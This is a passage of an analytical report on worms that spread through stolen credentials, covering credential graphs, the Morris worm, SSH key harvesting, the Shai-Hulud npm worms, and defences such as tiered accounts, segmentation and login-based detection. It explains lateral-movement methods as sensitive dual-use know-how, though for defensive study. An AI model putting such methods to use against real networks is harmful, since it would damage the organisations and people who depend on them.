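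In the earlier example, the stolen account had administrator rights on all 10,000 machines, which is an extreme case. Suppose instead that 1% of the machines hold an administrator credential valid on 4,000 machines, perhaps because one support team looks after every PC in a region. The worm exploits and searches every unpatched machine. The chance that at least one of them holds the credential follows the same formula as before.

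With 300 unpatched machines, it is again about 95%. The worm has already exploited about 3% of the 4,000 machines that accept the credential, or 120, so the outbreak grows from 300 machines to 300 + 4,000 − 120 = 4,180.

| Unpatched machines | Chance of finding the credential | Machines infected without it | Machines infected with it | Average outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 300 | 4,180 | 3,990 |
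| 50 | 39% | 50 | 4,030 | 1,620 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 4,006 | 390 |

As before, patching reduces the chance of the larger outbreak much more than its size, and most of the benefit comes late. The first 150 patches lower the chance only from 95% to 78%, because the worm still has 150 unpatched machines to search. The last 50 patches lower it from 39% to zero. An organisation that stops when nearly everything is patched therefore misses much of the protection that full patching would provide.

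The 4,180 figure accounts for only one credential. The worm would probably find others on the machines it entered, and some of those might give it access to part of the remaining 5,820.

The percentages rest on an assumption of independence. They treat unpatched machines as no more and no less likely than other machines to hold the credential, and they treat each machine as a separate chance. Either part could be wrong. A forgotten PC that the support team doesn't manage may miss its patches and also never receive an administrator's login. On the other hand, a company may leave an old server unpatched because an important application depends on it, and administrators may log in to that server every day. The result is sensitive to which kind of machine is more common:

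| Share of unpatched machines holding the credential | 300 unpatched | 50 unpatched | 10 unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 45% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 95% | 39% | 10% |
| 3% | over 99.9% | 78% | 26% |

Clustering also lowers the worm's chance of finding a technician's credential. Suppose the 300 unpatched machines are in 30 offices of ten, and the credential is either on all ten machines in an office or on none. The worm then has only 30 independent chances of finding it, and its probability of success falls from 95% to 26%. Once the worm has the credential, none of these changes affects the size of the outbreak much.

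The EternalGlue tests at Trafigura suggest that 1% may be too low for some companies. EternalGlue found useful credentials after exploiting three unpatched machines in one test and one in another. If only one machine in a hundred held useful credentials, the chances of this would have been about 3% in the first test and 1% in the second. But two tests at one company are a very small sample, and the testers were looking for conditions in which the worm would spread.

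### Powell's study of a Windows network

Powell, at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, built a credential graph for a working Windows network of 3,791 systems. He combined a list of who had administrator rights on each system with seven days of login records, from which he inferred whose credentials were likely to be on each system. He merged near-identical systems, such as the nodes of a computing cluster, so his graphs have somewhat fewer points than the network has systems.

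Powell first left out the login records and counted only local accounts, which belong to one machine and leave their credentials stored there permanently. The average system could reach 2.9 others, and the longest chain had five steps. A worm with only these credentials would barely have spread. But he found 56 systems, about 1.5% of the total, that gave unusually wide or far-reaching access. Two of the most prominent could each reach 80 others.

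The login records showed that administrators' recent logins had left credentials on 362 systems, about a tenth of the network. When Powell included them, the number of links rose from 8,747 to 547,334, though an inventory of missing patches would have been the same. The average system could reach 373 of the 3,601 systems in the new graph.

The average of 373 reachable machines probably describes very few systems. Local accounts on only 35 of roughly 2,000 workstations gave access to a system where an administrator had an active session. If the other systems without such a session could reach only two or three machines each, the remaining 400 or so must have been able to reach more than 3,000 each to produce that average. So a worm that started on a random machine would usually have infected almost nothing, but about one time in ten it would have infected most of the network. The random-graph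 formula would have predicted near-total spread from any machine, since the average system had 152 outgoing links. It fails here because so many of those links start from the same few hundred systems.

Powell studied the routes between these systems with three models of a spreading attacker. The first attacker moves at random, and the second knows where the powerful accounts are and takes the shortest route to them. The third has a 10% chance of being detected at each new login, and detection ends the attack. In the first two models, every attempt to steal a credential succeeds and nobody notices.

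Powell used the models to find 348 of what he calls escalators, systems from which a lesser administrator's credential leads in one step to a more powerful one. In one case, an administrator could access only 22 systems, but on one of them a colleague had left a credential that gave access to 2,450. An attacker who knew which system to choose would have gained access to 2,429 new systems, while one who chose at random would have gained 110 on average. This difference matters less for a worm than for a human intruder, because a worm can copy itself to all 22.

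Powell's data also allow a partial test of the 1% in the worked example. He found 35 active sessions belonging to domain administrators, who generally have rights on every machine in a domain, so about 1% of systems held such a credential. But some 230 other systems could reach at least one of those sessions by credential chaining, which raises the share of systems that led to a domain administrator to about 7%. At 7%, a worm that exploits ten random machines has a 52% chance of finding a way to such an account, compared with 10% at the original 1%. The example therefore makes patching look more effective than it would have been on this network.

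The type of machine seems to have made little difference. The 149 systems one step from a domain administrator's session included 78 workstations and 71 other systems, about 4% of all systems in each category. This gives mild support to the independence assumption but doesn't test it directly, because Powell's data don't include which systems lacked patches.

He then recalculated the graph with two defences in place. Blocking remote logins by local accounts shortened the longest chain from five steps to two. Of the two systems that had been able to reach 80 others, one could now reach only three, but the other could still reach 67. Remote Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps administrators' credentials off the machines they log in to remotely, reduced the average reach from 373 systems to 270. It also cut exposed domain administrator sessions from 35 to 25, and systems one step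 away from those sessions from 149 to 94. Most of the systems that benefited were servers, so an attacker who began by tricking an office worker would have had the same chance as before.

These calculations support the view that shared access sets the limit, because Powell changed that limit substantially without patching anything. They also show how much the limit depends on the organisation. Powell warns that his figures describe one network and offers them mainly to demonstrate the method.

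### Identity snowball attacks

Ten years earlier, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon had found a much more exposed network. They call credential chaining an "identity snowball" attack. They studied an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts, using records from eight and a half days in March 2007.

Dunagan and colleagues' graph includes accounts and security groups as well as machines. A machine links to every account that logged in to it, an account links to the groups it belongs to, and both accounts and groups link to the machines they administer. The graph has about 4.5 million links. They chose 1,000 machines at random from those with at least one login and followed the links from each. From 981 of them, an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

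Almost any machine with a user could therefore have started a large outbreak in this organisation. The share of machines that led to one was 98%, compared with 1% in the worked example, and patching all but a handful of machines would hardly have lowered the risk. The main reason seems to have been carelessness with access rather than the organisation's size. Some machines gave administrator rights to groups containing thousands of accounts, and automated maintenance scripts logged in to large numbers of machines under powerful accounts.

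For confidentiality, Dunagan and colleagues did not publish any count above 1,000, which is only half a percent of the network, so we can't tell from the 98% figure whether an attacker could have reached most of the organisation or just a small part of it. The sample also left out machines that nobody had logged in to during the period. The main calculation leaves out the time of each login, which amounts to assuming that everyone who had used a machine would return to it while the attacker waited.

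Heat-ray, the program that gave the paper its title, looks for small sets of links whose removal would split the graph into separate pieces. It proposes changes, learns which kinds an administrator will accept, and tries again. The first round removed administrator rights from nine large groups and changed how 69 scripts logged in, which reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453 per 1,000. After ten rounds the number was 41, a fall of 96%. The ten rounds took less than three hours of computing and review.

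Simpler rules did much worse. Dunagan and colleagues found that removing the rights of large groups that controlled many machines left 503 dangerous starting machines, restricting each powerful account to a single machine left 776, and doing both left 240. Heat-ray did better because it considers where a link sits in the whole graph. A link between two otherwise separate parts of a network can matter more than hundreds of links within one part. All of these figures come from recalculating the graph with the links removed, so they show what the changes would achieve if the organisation made and kept to them.

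In 2009 Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack on the internal network of a large company. NotPetya was one, eight years later, and human intruders now use the same method routinely. SpecterOps (2025), a company that sells software for mapping these graphs, describes an intrusion by the ransomware group Storm-0501 as an "identity snowball". The intruders stole one credential after another until they had a domain administrator's rights, then moved into the victim's cloud accounts.

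Bush, a consultant at the security firm The Missing Link, writes that in most of the firm's internal tests its staff gain control of the Windows domain without using an exploit like EternalBlue. They start with administrator rights on one machine, look for machines where users with more privileges are logged in, and steal those users' credentials. Bush doesn't say how many tests the firm ran, and companies that sell such services have reason to stress the danger. Skilled testers can also choose their route in a way that NotPetya could not. Still, the firm's experience fits the graphs, in which a short chain often leads to a powerful account.

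### New logins during an outbreak

The set of machines a worm can reach with stolen credentials can grow during an outbreak, unlike the set of unpatched machines. Each time an administrator logs in to an infected machine, the worm gains a new credential and access to every machine that credential opens. A worm that has run out of machines to infect can therefore wait for another such login and start spreading again.

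Dunagan and colleagues tested this argument under assumptions that favour the defender. They assumed that every credential disappeared from a machine immediately after the login, and that no login observed during the study would happen again. An attacker could then use a credential only if they already controlled the machine when someone logged in. Dunagan and colleagues started from 100 randomly chosen machines and replayed the logins in order. In the median case, the attacker controlled more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

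Waiting has a similar effect in the 10,000-machine example. Suppose ten machines are infected, none of them holds the 4,000-machine credential at first, and administrators' logins leave it on a different random 1% of machines each day. The worm then gets ten new chances each day to find the credential. The chance that it has succeeded is 39% after five days, the same as if it had searched 50 machines once, and 95% after 30 days, as with 300 machines. So a worm that goes unnoticed for a month on ten machines may be as dangerous as one that exploits 300 in an afternoon. In practice administrators tend to return to the same machines, so the chance would probably rise more slowly.

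NotPetya could make little use of new logins, because it restarted most of its victims within an hour and left many of them unusable. A worm that keeps its victims running, as Conficker did, has much more time to use them. Conficker began spreading through a Windows flaw in 2008, and it could also spread over a network with the credentials of whoever was logged in. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Win32/Conficker worm* tells technicians cleaning an infected machine to log in with a local account if they can, and above all not with a domain administrator's, because the worm would use that login to reach other machines. The alert also warns that a careless clean-up can reinfect machines already cleaned.

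The people responding to an outbreak often have the widest access, and they log in to the infected machines. On the example network with ten unpatched machines, the worm has a 10% chance of finding the credential for 4,000 machines on its own. If a member of the support team uses that credential to log in to one of the ten and investigate while the worm is still running, the login gives the worm the credential.

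## The view that credential-driven spread can still be contained

The support team in that example could also disable the account. One change on a domain controller would block new logins with it on all 4,000 machines, whichever infected machine they came from. If 100 machines hold the credential, this would remove about 400,000 arrows from the credential graph. Protecting the same machines from an exploit would require patching each one.

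On this view, stolen credentials let a worm infect more machines, but an organisation can still limit how many. A credential works only on machines that accept it, and the worm needs enough rights there to install itself. Most operating systems record each remote login by default, so the worm leaves a trail. The organisation can also revoke a credential by changing, disabling or expiring it. At Trafigura, one protective setting on important accounts was probably enough to stall EternalGlue on a machine the worm fully controlled.

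### What each defence removes from the credential graph

Defenders can stop malware from using a credential to spread directly from machine A to machine B by keeping the credential off A, removing its rights on B, or blocking connections from A to B.

Blocking one remote administration tool does none of these, so Microsoft advises organisations to focus on the stage where an attacker gains privileges. It adds that defences at this stage also help against intruders who steal data, because NotPetya copied those intruders' methods.

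**Unique local administrator passwords** remove the arrows between machines that share a password. Windows PCs have a built-in administrator account, and a company that sets up all its PCs from one master copy may give that account the same password on every PC. If 2,000 PCs share a password, each can open the other 1,999, which makes nearly four million arrows. Microsoft's *How to mitigate rapid cyberattacks such as Petya and WannaCrypt* (2018) points readers to a Microsoft tool that automatically gives each PC a different random password. Blocking remote logins by local accounts, one of the two defences that Powell tested, has much the same effect.

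Domain accounts need other measures, because a technician who logs in to a PC may leave behind a credential that works on thousands of others. **Protected credential storage** keeps that credential in a part of memory that even the PC's administrator can't read, or keeps it off the PC altogether, so malware there can't steal it and use it to spread. However, the malware may still be able to act through the technician's session while it is open.

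**Separate administrator tiers** restrict where powerful accounts log in. Domain administrators use their accounts only on domain controllers and a few dedicated workstations. Servers are managed with a second set of accounts, and office PCs with a third. A worm on an office PC should then find no credential more powerful than a PC technician's.

That credential might still open 4,000 PCs, so the company would also have to replace the account with several that each open fewer. Suppose it creates 20 accounts for 200 PCs each, and 1% of machines, chosen at random, hold the credential for one of these accounts. Each stolen credential then leads to 200 × 0.01 = 2 more on average, and the worm will usually still infect most of the 4,000. With 80 accounts for 50 PCs each, a stolen credential leads to only 0.5 more on average. A worm that exploits 300 unpatched machines then finds about three credentials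 on them and about six altogether. Each opens 50 PCs, so the worm infects roughly 600 machines instead of 4,180.

Real technicians would mostly log in to PCs in their own group, where the worm would find only a credential it already had. So even the 20 larger accounts might contain the worm fairly well.

**Segmentation** uses firewalls to block connections between parts of a network, so a worm with a valid stolen password can't reach the machine that would accept it. Office PCs rarely need to accept connections from each other, so a company can block these with little disruption, which also stops exploits. Microsoft's 2018 recommendations include this only as an additional measure, but another Microsoft post, about ransomware that intruders spread by hand, lists it among the most important. Management servers still have to connect to almost everything, so a worm that takes over one of them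 can get around the firewalls.

**Multi-factor login** requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. It is less effective against a worm that reuses a session in which the user has already entered the code. Windows file sharing and remote management usually don't require a second factor either. SpecterOps (2025) argues that organisations focus too much on preventing unauthorised logins, because an attacker who is already inside can often move without logging in. SpecterOps sells an alternative, but NotPetya's reuse of live sessions supports its argument.

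### How long a stolen credential lasts

Credentials also disappear with time, some much faster than others. Hagberg and colleagues describe two kinds used on Windows networks. Kerberos tickets, which a domain controller issues as temporary proof of a login, last ten hours by default, though some can be renewed for up to a week. A computer keeps them only while the user is logged in. Password hashes for NTLM, another Windows login system, work until the user changes the password, and they often stay on a computer after the user logs out, until it restarts.

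A shorter lifetime reduces the number of machines that hold a credential at any moment. Suppose the support team in the 10,000-machine example logs in to 20 different machines a day, and each machine keeps the credential for five days, until it restarts. Then 100 machines hold the credential at any time, the 1% used earlier.

| How long the credential lasts | Machines holding it | Chance that 300 unpatched machines include one |
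|---|---|---|
| Five days | 100 | 95% |
| Ten hours | up to 20 | up to 46% |
| One hour | about 2 during the working day | 6% |

The benefit is smaller if nobody notices the worm. Each of the team's 20 daily logins has a 3% chance of landing on one of the 300 infected machines, however briefly the credential stays there. The worm has about a 46% chance of capturing a credential on the first day and a 95% chance within five days. A worm that moves in minutes, as EternalGlue did, can easily use a credential that lasts an hour before it expires.

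Hagberg and colleagues did not test lifetimes directly. They did simulate limits on the number of stored credentials, which are related because a new login on a full computer pushed out the oldest credential. They concluded that a limit of four or fewer, applied to both computers and accounts, would do the most to break up the large cluster. But most of the computers had only one user, so no other user's login would push out the stored credential, though an expiry time would still remove it. They also assumed that people would keep working as before. In practice, users who lost their stored credentials would have to log in more often, which would put some of those credentials back.

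### Removing machines faster than the worm adds them

Containment doesn't require an organisation to remove every arrow. Carpenter (2026), in *Cyber Power Through Propagation Control*, treats stolen credentials, excessive rights and software flaws as routes for a single epidemic. Machines and accounts start as susceptible. They become exposed when an intruder gains access and infectious when the intruder uses them to spread, and they end up quarantined or recovered. If β is the rate at which an infectious machine compromises others, γ the rate at which defenders isolate infectious machines and ρ the rate at which they clean them, the reproduction number is

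R₀ = β / (γ + ρ)

The delay between exposure and infectiousness does not affect whether the outbreak grows, much as dormancy did not in Chernikova and colleagues' model of WannaCry. The delay does change how quickly the outbreak grows.

Suppose each infected machine infects four others an hour, and defenders isolate or clean each one after 30 minutes on average. Each machine then infects an average of two others before it is removed, so R₀ is 4 × 0.5 = 2. To stop the growth, defenders can either cut the average removal time to under 15 minutes or keep it at 30 minutes and bring the infection rate below two an hour per machine.

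Carpenter argues that segmentation and tighter access rights lower β before an attack begins, while better staffing and automation mostly raise γ. Revocation can lower β during an outbreak. If three of the four new infections an hour come through one stolen account, disabling it reduces β to 1 and R₀ to 0.5, even if nobody cleans machines any faster. Isolating one infected machine does much less when other infected machines hold the same credential.

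Nobody has tested the formula on data from real intrusions. Carpenter describes the model as theoretical and ran no experiments, but proposes ways to estimate the rates from a company's security records. Two of these could make a network look safer than it is. One estimates β by dividing new compromises by observed attempts, which gives a chance per attempt rather than a rate per hour. A worm that succeeds in one attempt out of ten and makes 40 attempts an hour has a β of 4, but this method would estimate it as 0.1.

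The estimate of ρ uses the time between isolating a machine and cleaning it. An isolated machine can no longer infect others, so this time shouldn't affect R₀. If defenders isolate machines after 30 minutes and clean them 30 minutes later, Carpenter's method gives γ = 2 and ρ = 2. R₀ then appears to be 1 when it is really 2.

The formula also assumes that all infectious machines are alike, but in Powell's network most systems could reach very few others, while a few hundred could probably reach thousands. Carpenter acknowledges the simplification and leaves a version for uneven networks to later work. For now, the formula is most useful for showing how removal time trades off against the rate of spread.

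### Detecting lateral movement from login records

Defenders can remove a machine within minutes only if they know it is infected. CyberScoop reports that 82% of the attacks that the security company CrowdStrike detected in 2025 involved no malware. The intruders used legitimate tools and credentials, so a search for malicious files would have missed them, but their logins would normally have left records.

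In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) built a detector from such records at the file storage company Dropbox. They had 784 million successful logins from 15 months, covering 634 accounts and 2,327 machines. Most came from print jobs, automatic synchronisation and other routine traffic. Filtering these out left about 3.5 million logins.

Hopper searches for sequences of logins in which someone switches to another person's credential and then reaches a machine that their own account can't access. It doesn't alert on every unusual login, because people in a large company do unusual things all the time and there would be far too many false alarms. To find the suspicious sequences, it works out which earlier login probably led to each later one. If the switch is clear, it raises an alert. If several people were logged in to the same server and any of them could have made the next login,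 it compares the sequence with past ones and alerts only on the most suspicious, with a target of about five alerts a day.

Dropbox had no known real attacks of this kind, so Ho and colleagues tested Hopper on one exercise by the company's own attack team and 326 simulated attacks. Hopper detected 309 of the 327 (94.5%), including the exercise, and raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. The best earlier detector raised 27,927 false alarms when tuned to catch as many attacks as Hopper, and caught only 156 attacks when limited to about the same number of false alarms.

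Nine of the 18 misses came from errors in Dropbox's records, such as a server listed as a laptop. In the other nine, the simulated attacker used only routes that the credential's real owner had often taken. But from 37 of the 50 starting accounts, an attacker either couldn't reach the most valuable servers or had to make at least one unusual login on the way.

These rates may not carry over to worms. Ho and colleagues designed Hopper for intruders who move between machines manually, and explicitly left out self-spreading malware. One group of simulated attacks resembled a worm, using each stolen credential on every machine that would accept it, up to 50 machines. Hopper detected 107 of these 110 attacks. But an attack counted as detected if any of its logins caused an alert, even if the alert came after the attack had reached dozens of machines.

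Dropbox was also a favourable place to test Hopper, because the company tries to give employees only the access they need. A credential-stealing worm could spread furthest where many people have administrator rights on many machines, but an attacker there may not have to switch credentials, and Hopper would then find nothing suspicious. Ho and colleagues say that such organisations would gain more from fixing their access rights than from any detector.

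A security team can handle nine false alarms a day, but that many make an automatic response difficult. More than 40% of the false alarms from clear credential switches came from administrators setting up laptops for new owners. A company that disabled an account at every alert would regularly lock out its own support staff. If an analyst spends 30 minutes checking each alert first, the worm in the earlier example has an R₀ of 2 and keeps spreading.

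### How fast intruders move, and how ready organisations are

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to another, an interval it calls breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. These figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, so they may not represent all attacks. They measure the time to the first move, not how many machines the intruder took over afterwards.

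Another widely reported figure, 22 seconds, is a different measure, the median time between one criminal group gaining access and handing it to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, gives this figure for 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The time fell partly because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations followed this pattern.

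Detection is much slower. Kutscher reports that the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and that in 48% of cases the victim first learned of it from an outsider. Mandiant attributes the increase largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, who try to stay hidden for months. A worm that wrecks machines, as NotPetya did, would attract attention much sooner. Even so, since about half the victims in Mandiant's cases didn't discover the intrusion themselves, probably few organisations can remove infected machines within 15 minutes.

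Some attackers steal data before defenders can begin containment. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, without moving to another machine. The group targeted single sign-on accounts, which give access to many cloud applications through one login. Although defenders can cut off access to all of those applications by disabling the one account, a thief who takes it over can get into them just as quickly.

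There appears to be no recent public survey of how many organisations use the defences described above. In November 2017, five months after NotPetya, Microsoft polled IT professionals at a webinar attended by 845 people. Of those who responded, 83% said they could patch their workstations within 30 days, but 66% had never heard of Microsoft's plan for protecting administrator accounts. The obstacles they mentioned most often to following Microsoft's advice on rapid attacks were a lack of time, resources and support from management. Awareness elsewhere was probably lower, since these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

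The recent evidence is indirect. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions result from basic human and organisational failures, and he still has to recommend giving accounts no more access than they need. CyberScoop reports that more than a third of the cloud intrusions CrowdStrike helped to investigate in 2025 involved a valid or abused credential. Both sources draw on organisations that intruders had already entered, so we can learn little from them about how many others have protected themselves well.

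### Revoking credentials in an emergency

Critics of this view can reply that revocation works much better in theory than during an outbreak because it is slow. Someone has to notice the worm, work out which accounts it has compromised and get permission to disable them. EternalGlue reached a domain controller 12 minutes after it started. Even after a password change, an already issued Kerberos ticket may keep working until it expires, up to ten hours later by default. Securing local accounts takes even longer if staff have to change the passwords one machine at a time.

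Revocation can also be incomplete. A worm that holds 20 useful credentials still has 19 after the first is revoked. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups have exploited mistakes in the system that issues digital certificates for a Windows domain to create administrator accounts that survive password changes. Intruders also steal long-lived tokens for cloud services and persuade help desks to let them past multi-factor login. Microsoft warns that some ransomware groups remain active in a network after the victim has paid. The reported cases involve human intruders, and there is no sign that NotPetya created accounts to survive a clean-up, so this part of the objection is weaker for a scripted worm.

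The disruption caused by containment may be the hardest part to accept. Business software often runs under its own accounts and stops when someone disables them, and the support team needs its access to clean up. Microsoft reports that several organisations had a working Office 365 service that nobody could use, because logins went through domain controllers that NotPetya had taken down. Many fell back on text messages and WhatsApp, according to Microsoft's *Every Question Tells a Story*. A company that shut down its own domain controllers to stop a worm would cause many of the same failures.

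The reply is convincing against any plan that depends mainly on emergency revocation. It is much weaker against unique passwords, separate tiers and segmentation, which limit a worm however fast it moves because nobody has to react. These measures also make revocation easier to use. If an account manages 50 PCs, a duty analyst could reasonably disable it on suspicion, because doing so inconveniences one technician for an afternoon. The analyst would probably want to ask someone before disabling an account that manages 4,000.

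## Whether stolen credentials carry a worm from one organisation to another

Many credentials work outside the organisation where a worm finds them. Researchers have accounts at several universities, contractors log in to their clients' servers, and programmers publish code that thousands of companies install. A duty analyst can disable only their own company's accounts. That is enough if the stolen credentials don't work anywhere else, because the worm then needs some other way into the next organisation. NotPetya came close to this pattern, since it searched for victims mainly inside the networks it had already entered.

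### The Morris worm

The Morris worm began spreading on the evening of 2 November 1988 and infected thousands of computers. The whole internet had a little over 60,000 machines at the time (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). The worm carried two exploits, one for a mail program and one for a program that gave out information about a machine's users.

The worm also spread in two ways that needed no software flaw. First, many machines kept lists of trusted computers, whose users could log in without a password, and the worm read these lists to find machines that might accept it. Second, it guessed passwords. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) cites earlier research in which simple variations on the account holder's name matched up to 30% of passwords where users were careless. After a correct guess, the worm looked for other machines where the same person had an account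 and tried the same password there.

The worm crossed between organisations within minutes. According to the chronology in *A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989), the worm's files appeared on a machine at MIT at about 6 p.m. Pacific time. By 6:24 it had infected a machine at the RAND Corporation in California, by 7:04 a gateway at Berkeley, and by 8:49 the main computer of Utah's computer science department.

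Stolen credentials probably did little to carry the worm from one organisation to another. In the attacks on other universities for which Seeley gives a method, the worm used one of its two exploits. Berkeley's staff also saw it trying trusted logins, but the system-wide lists of trusted machines mostly named local ones, so these attempts may have been between Berkeley's own computers. Password guessing was also slow. Seeley estimated that the worm needed at least nine hours to work through its built-in list of 432 words, though it tried the easiest guesses first. The worm kept spreading even on systems that had fixed the mail program and switched off one of the remote-login services it used with guessed passwords.

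Each new copy of the worm also started without the passwords its parent had guessed, so the worm never accumulated passwords that would open more and more machines. Neither Spafford nor Seeley counts infections by method, so passwords may still have carried the worm between a few sites where the same person had accounts.

Programmers at Berkeley published a first set of fixes less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery. Meanwhile, administrators shut gateways between the national research networks to isolate it, which delayed email by up to several days. A closed gateway held up one early warning, with advice on stopping the worm, for almost two days. The worm never reached neighbouring networks such as BITNET, regardless of any shared passwords, because it could run only over internet protocols.

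The fixes closed both flaws but left the trusted-machine lists and reused passwords in place. Seeley thought these would be far harder to deal with, because people disliked typing a password for every local machine and remembering a different one for each. Lawrence Livermore laboratory did make all its users change their passwords, according to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, part of an analysis published at MIT.

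### Remote-login keys and lists of past connections

In 2004 a single intruder broke into universities, companies, national laboratories, supercomputing centres and military sites, largely by logging in with other people's credentials. The victims used SSH, a program for logging in to another computer over an encrypted connection. SSH keeps a list of the machines each user has connected to, so it can recognise them next time. Logs at one site recorded connections to the listed machines immediately after the intruder read the list.

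*Inoculating SSH Against Address Harvesting* (Schechter, Jung and colleagues, 2006) measured how far these lists could lead a worm. Volunteers on 173 machines ran a program that collected the lists of 2,477 users, with names and addresses disguised. Together the lists contained 12,035 different machines. About 60% of the connections led to a nearby address, in the same block of roughly 65,000 addresses, and about 30% led to a distant one, in a different block of 16.8 million. Of the 63 machines where the study covered every user, half had at least 14 distant machines on their lists.

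Users can log in to SSH with a key stored in a file instead of a password, and they can encrypt the file so that a thief can't use it. Of the 447 key files in the study, 276 (62%) were unencrypted, and the accounts with an unencrypted key listed 36% of all the machines. If distant machines were as common among these as elsewhere, about 11% of all the machines, or 1,300, were both distant and listed by an account with an unencrypted key.

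The true number of crossings was probably lower. A list records where someone has connected, but their key may no longer work there, or may never have worked. A distant address can also belong to the same organisation. The sample was far from typical, because 73 of the 173 machines were in the domain used by American universities, where people often have accounts at several institutions. But the 2004 break-ins show that enough of these connections worked for one person to get into many organisations.

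A stolen key is much less useful without a list of addresses to try it on. Schechter and colleagues calculated that even if a credential worked on 1,000 distant machines, an intruder probing random addresses would need more than two million attempts to find the first. With the address lists stored on each machine, an intruder could get from a typical machine to over a hundred others in two steps and about 2,000 in three. Those last two figures assume an exploit that works on most SSH servers. The researchers give no such figures for stolen keys alone, which would have reached fewer machines.

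Their main proposal was to store the names in each list as hashes, which SSH can check against the name a user types but an intruder can't simply read. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used version of the program, added this in March 2005, though without a tool for converting every existing list on a system. Hashing leaves the stolen key valid, and a worm could still wait for the user to connect somewhere. An intruder can also easily guess the addresses of nearby machines, so hashing protected distant sites better than local ones, which suits the aim of stopping a worm at an organisation's border.

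A few users and machines mattered far more than the rest. The lists of 5% of users contained over 75% of the destinations, and four machines each had more than 100 users and 1,000 destinations. These four machines were probably gateways, which people log in to on their way to other machines. Schechter and colleagues therefore developed a way to connect through a gateway without exposing credentials on it.

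No true SSH worm had appeared when they wrote. Twenty years later, in February 2026, the security company Socket found a worm in at least 19 software packages that could spread over SSH, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026). The worm used SSH only as a fallback. It spread mainly by publishing infected software under its victims' names, a method it copied from Shai-Hulud.

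### The Shai-Hulud worms

Shai-Hulud spreads through npm, the largest public registry of JavaScript code. Programmers publish packages there, and other people's projects download them, often automatically when a build system assembles the software. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code in repositories, owns npm. A publishing token is a credential that lets a program release new versions of the token owner's packages.

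CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) describes the first wave, in September 2025. Once on a developer's machine, the worm searched for credentials, including GitHub tokens and keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, and sent them to the attacker. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to other packages and published the infected versions. Anyone who installed one of these could spread the worm further.

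None of these steps needs an unpatched flaw. npm normally runs a package's setup code during installation and accepts new versions from anyone with a valid token. A firewall between two companies does little to stop the worm, because the victim's own machine starts the download. The worm spreads only when an infected version is installed, but build systems run many installations unattended.

*Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (CSA Singapore, 2025) reports that the first wave started with one package. It soon spread between companies, and CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, notes that the account that publishes CrowdStrike's packages was allegedly compromised. The security site BeyondMachines reported that a second wave in November infected packages from Zapier, PostHog, Postman and others.

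Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that a criminal group called TeamPCP started the wave of 11 May 2026 without a stolen credential, by exploiting a mistake in how TanStack, a widely used family of packages, built its releases. The worm then took publishing credentials from the build system and spread to packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day, so other people may be behind some of the later waves. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies that confirmed exposure to the campaign.

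On 19 May the attackers used one maintainer's account to infect hundreds of packages, most of them for drawing charts, as reported in The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). The next large wave, ChainDrop, hit packages that together had two billion installations a month, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026).

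The autumn outbreaks were smaller. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that a known version of the worm returned after 111 days. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes an October outbreak at Tensorlake, a company that provides isolated environments for running AI agents. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026) covers a similar worm that researchers found later that month in both npm packages and GitHub repositories.

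| Wave | Reported size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | more than 500 packages | CISA |
| November 2025 | hundreds of packages | BeyondMachines |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 packages, and more than 2,500 repositories created with stolen tokens | The Hacker News |
| August 2026 (ChainDrop) | more than 400 packages | Muncaster |
| September 2026 | 4 releases | Woollacott |
| 8 October 2026 | 1 package | Mishcon de Reya |
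| Late October 2026 | 25 package names, and 42 repositories with 11 legitimate owners | IlSoftware.it |

These counts are rough. On the day that CISA reported more than 500 packages, CSA Singapore was still reporting just over 180. For ChainDrop, *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* (Antipov, 2026) gives a later figure of 444, but TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives about three times as many. TechRadar may have counted each infected version as a package.

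The number of packages is also a poor measure of how far a worm has travelled. The 323 packages in May were all tied to one account, and nearly all the infected versions came out within 22 minutes. A single credential gave access to all of the packages, much as one administrator account was valid on 4,000 machines, so the worm needed only one step to reach them.

The number of repositories is closer to a count of victims, because the malware could use a stolen GitHub token to create a repository and store the stolen data there. The security company StepSecurity treated the 2,500 repositories as a minimum number of affected environments. The true number might be higher, since the malware created repositories only when its other ways of sending data failed, or lower, since one token could have created several.

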